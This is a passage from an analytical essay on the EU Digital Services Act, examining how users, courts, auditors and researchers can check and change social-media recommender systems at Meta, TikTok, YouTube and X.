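- A system that keeps changing has no single state to disclose.

An explanation can improve a user's understanding of a ranking without giving her more effective control over it. Suppose a woman reads that Instagram's ranking depends partly on how likely she is to comment, and she thinks this brings her too many arguments. She can choose the feed that isn't based on profiling or leave Instagram, but she can't make Meta give comments less weight.

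Ananny and Crawford therefore recommended looking beyond the algorithm's internals to the whole system of people, institutions and technology around it. The Dutch case supports them, because Meta changed its apps after a court threatened it with penalties. The judges only needed to know what happened to a user's choice, which anyone could see by closing and reopening the app. Similarly, a Commission official told Martin that investigators had not really needed access to TikTok's exact algorithm. They used internal documents and data, and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and other experts.

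A document that helps few users may still help a lawyer, journalist or regulator who can act for many. In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) found a serious flaw in the risk report that TikTok had to publish. TikTok tries to avoid showing many similar videos in a row when the theme could be harmful if repeated. It cited the number of videos it had removed for breaking its rules as part of its evidence that the remaining risk was only "medium". But the repeated videos don't break the rules, so the number removed doesn't show whether users still see many of them in a row.

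### Auditors, researchers and regulators

The law gives institutions several ways to inspect platforms, which is meant to make up for the limits of individual users. The largest platforms must undergo an independent audit every year. Solarova et al. and the Knight-Georgetown Institute show that the first auditors checked users' control over rankings in quite different ways.

| Platform | What the auditor reported |
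|---|---|
| YouTube | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings, and concluded that users' choices influenced them |
| Facebook and Instagram | Checked that users could select an option and that it was easy to reach |
| TikTok | Examined the controls, but could not establish that they had worked throughout the audit period |
| X | Cut back planned tests, including those of the non-profiled option, for lack of experts |

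YouTube's auditors came closest to measuring effective control, though they did not publish how much influence the controls had. Facebook's and Instagram's auditors found the controls "directly and easily accessible". About a year after the audited period, the Amsterdam court found that the controls did not meet that description on several parts of the same platforms. The interface may have changed, but an auditor who checks only that a control works could also miss that it resets itself.

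Auditors may even have a reason not to examine platforms too closely. Solarova and colleagues found that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditors admitted they could not verify something, while other platforms passed with claims no better supported. They also warn that auditors could become financially dependent on the platforms they audit.

Risk assessments have a similar weakness because platforms assess themselves. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) found that many assessments focused on what users post and neglected the platform's design. A company that blames harmful videos for the danger has little reason to examine how often it recommends them.

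Under Article 40, outside researchers approved by a national regulator can request data that platforms don't publish. Fabbri quotes examples that include the data used to personalise recommendations and the results of tests on new features. Researchers could use such data to find out how often a stated reason had affected a ranking, whereas tests with sock-puppet accounts can only suggest this. But access is not automatic. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access even to public data.

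The right to data may extend to the recommender's code, but code alone may not be enough. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced X's published code back from the user's timeline to the components that feed it. They checked whether each component was part of the running system and classified how far outsiders could inspect it. They also discuss what else X would have to release for a meaningful audit. As with the missing weights, an auditor can know the form of a calculation and still be unable to reproduce a ranking.

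Institutions can therefore discover and change things that users can't, but they don't know what each user wants. The Commission chose to investigate videos about sadness and body image. A man who sees too many betting videos, or a woman who doesn't see her sister's posts, may have to wait a long time for an investigation into their problem. They need controls that work for them, and regulators can help by making companies respect their choices.

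The Dutch court made Meta save people's choice of feed without deciding which feed they should read. The Commission is asking TikTok to make a larger change by basing recommendations on what users say they want instead of on signals such as how long they watch. An EU law on children's use of social media, proposed in September 2026, would ban platforms from recommending content to children based on engagement signals alone. If a platform still combined a child's request for fewer diet videos with how long she watched them, somebody would have to check how much the request counted.
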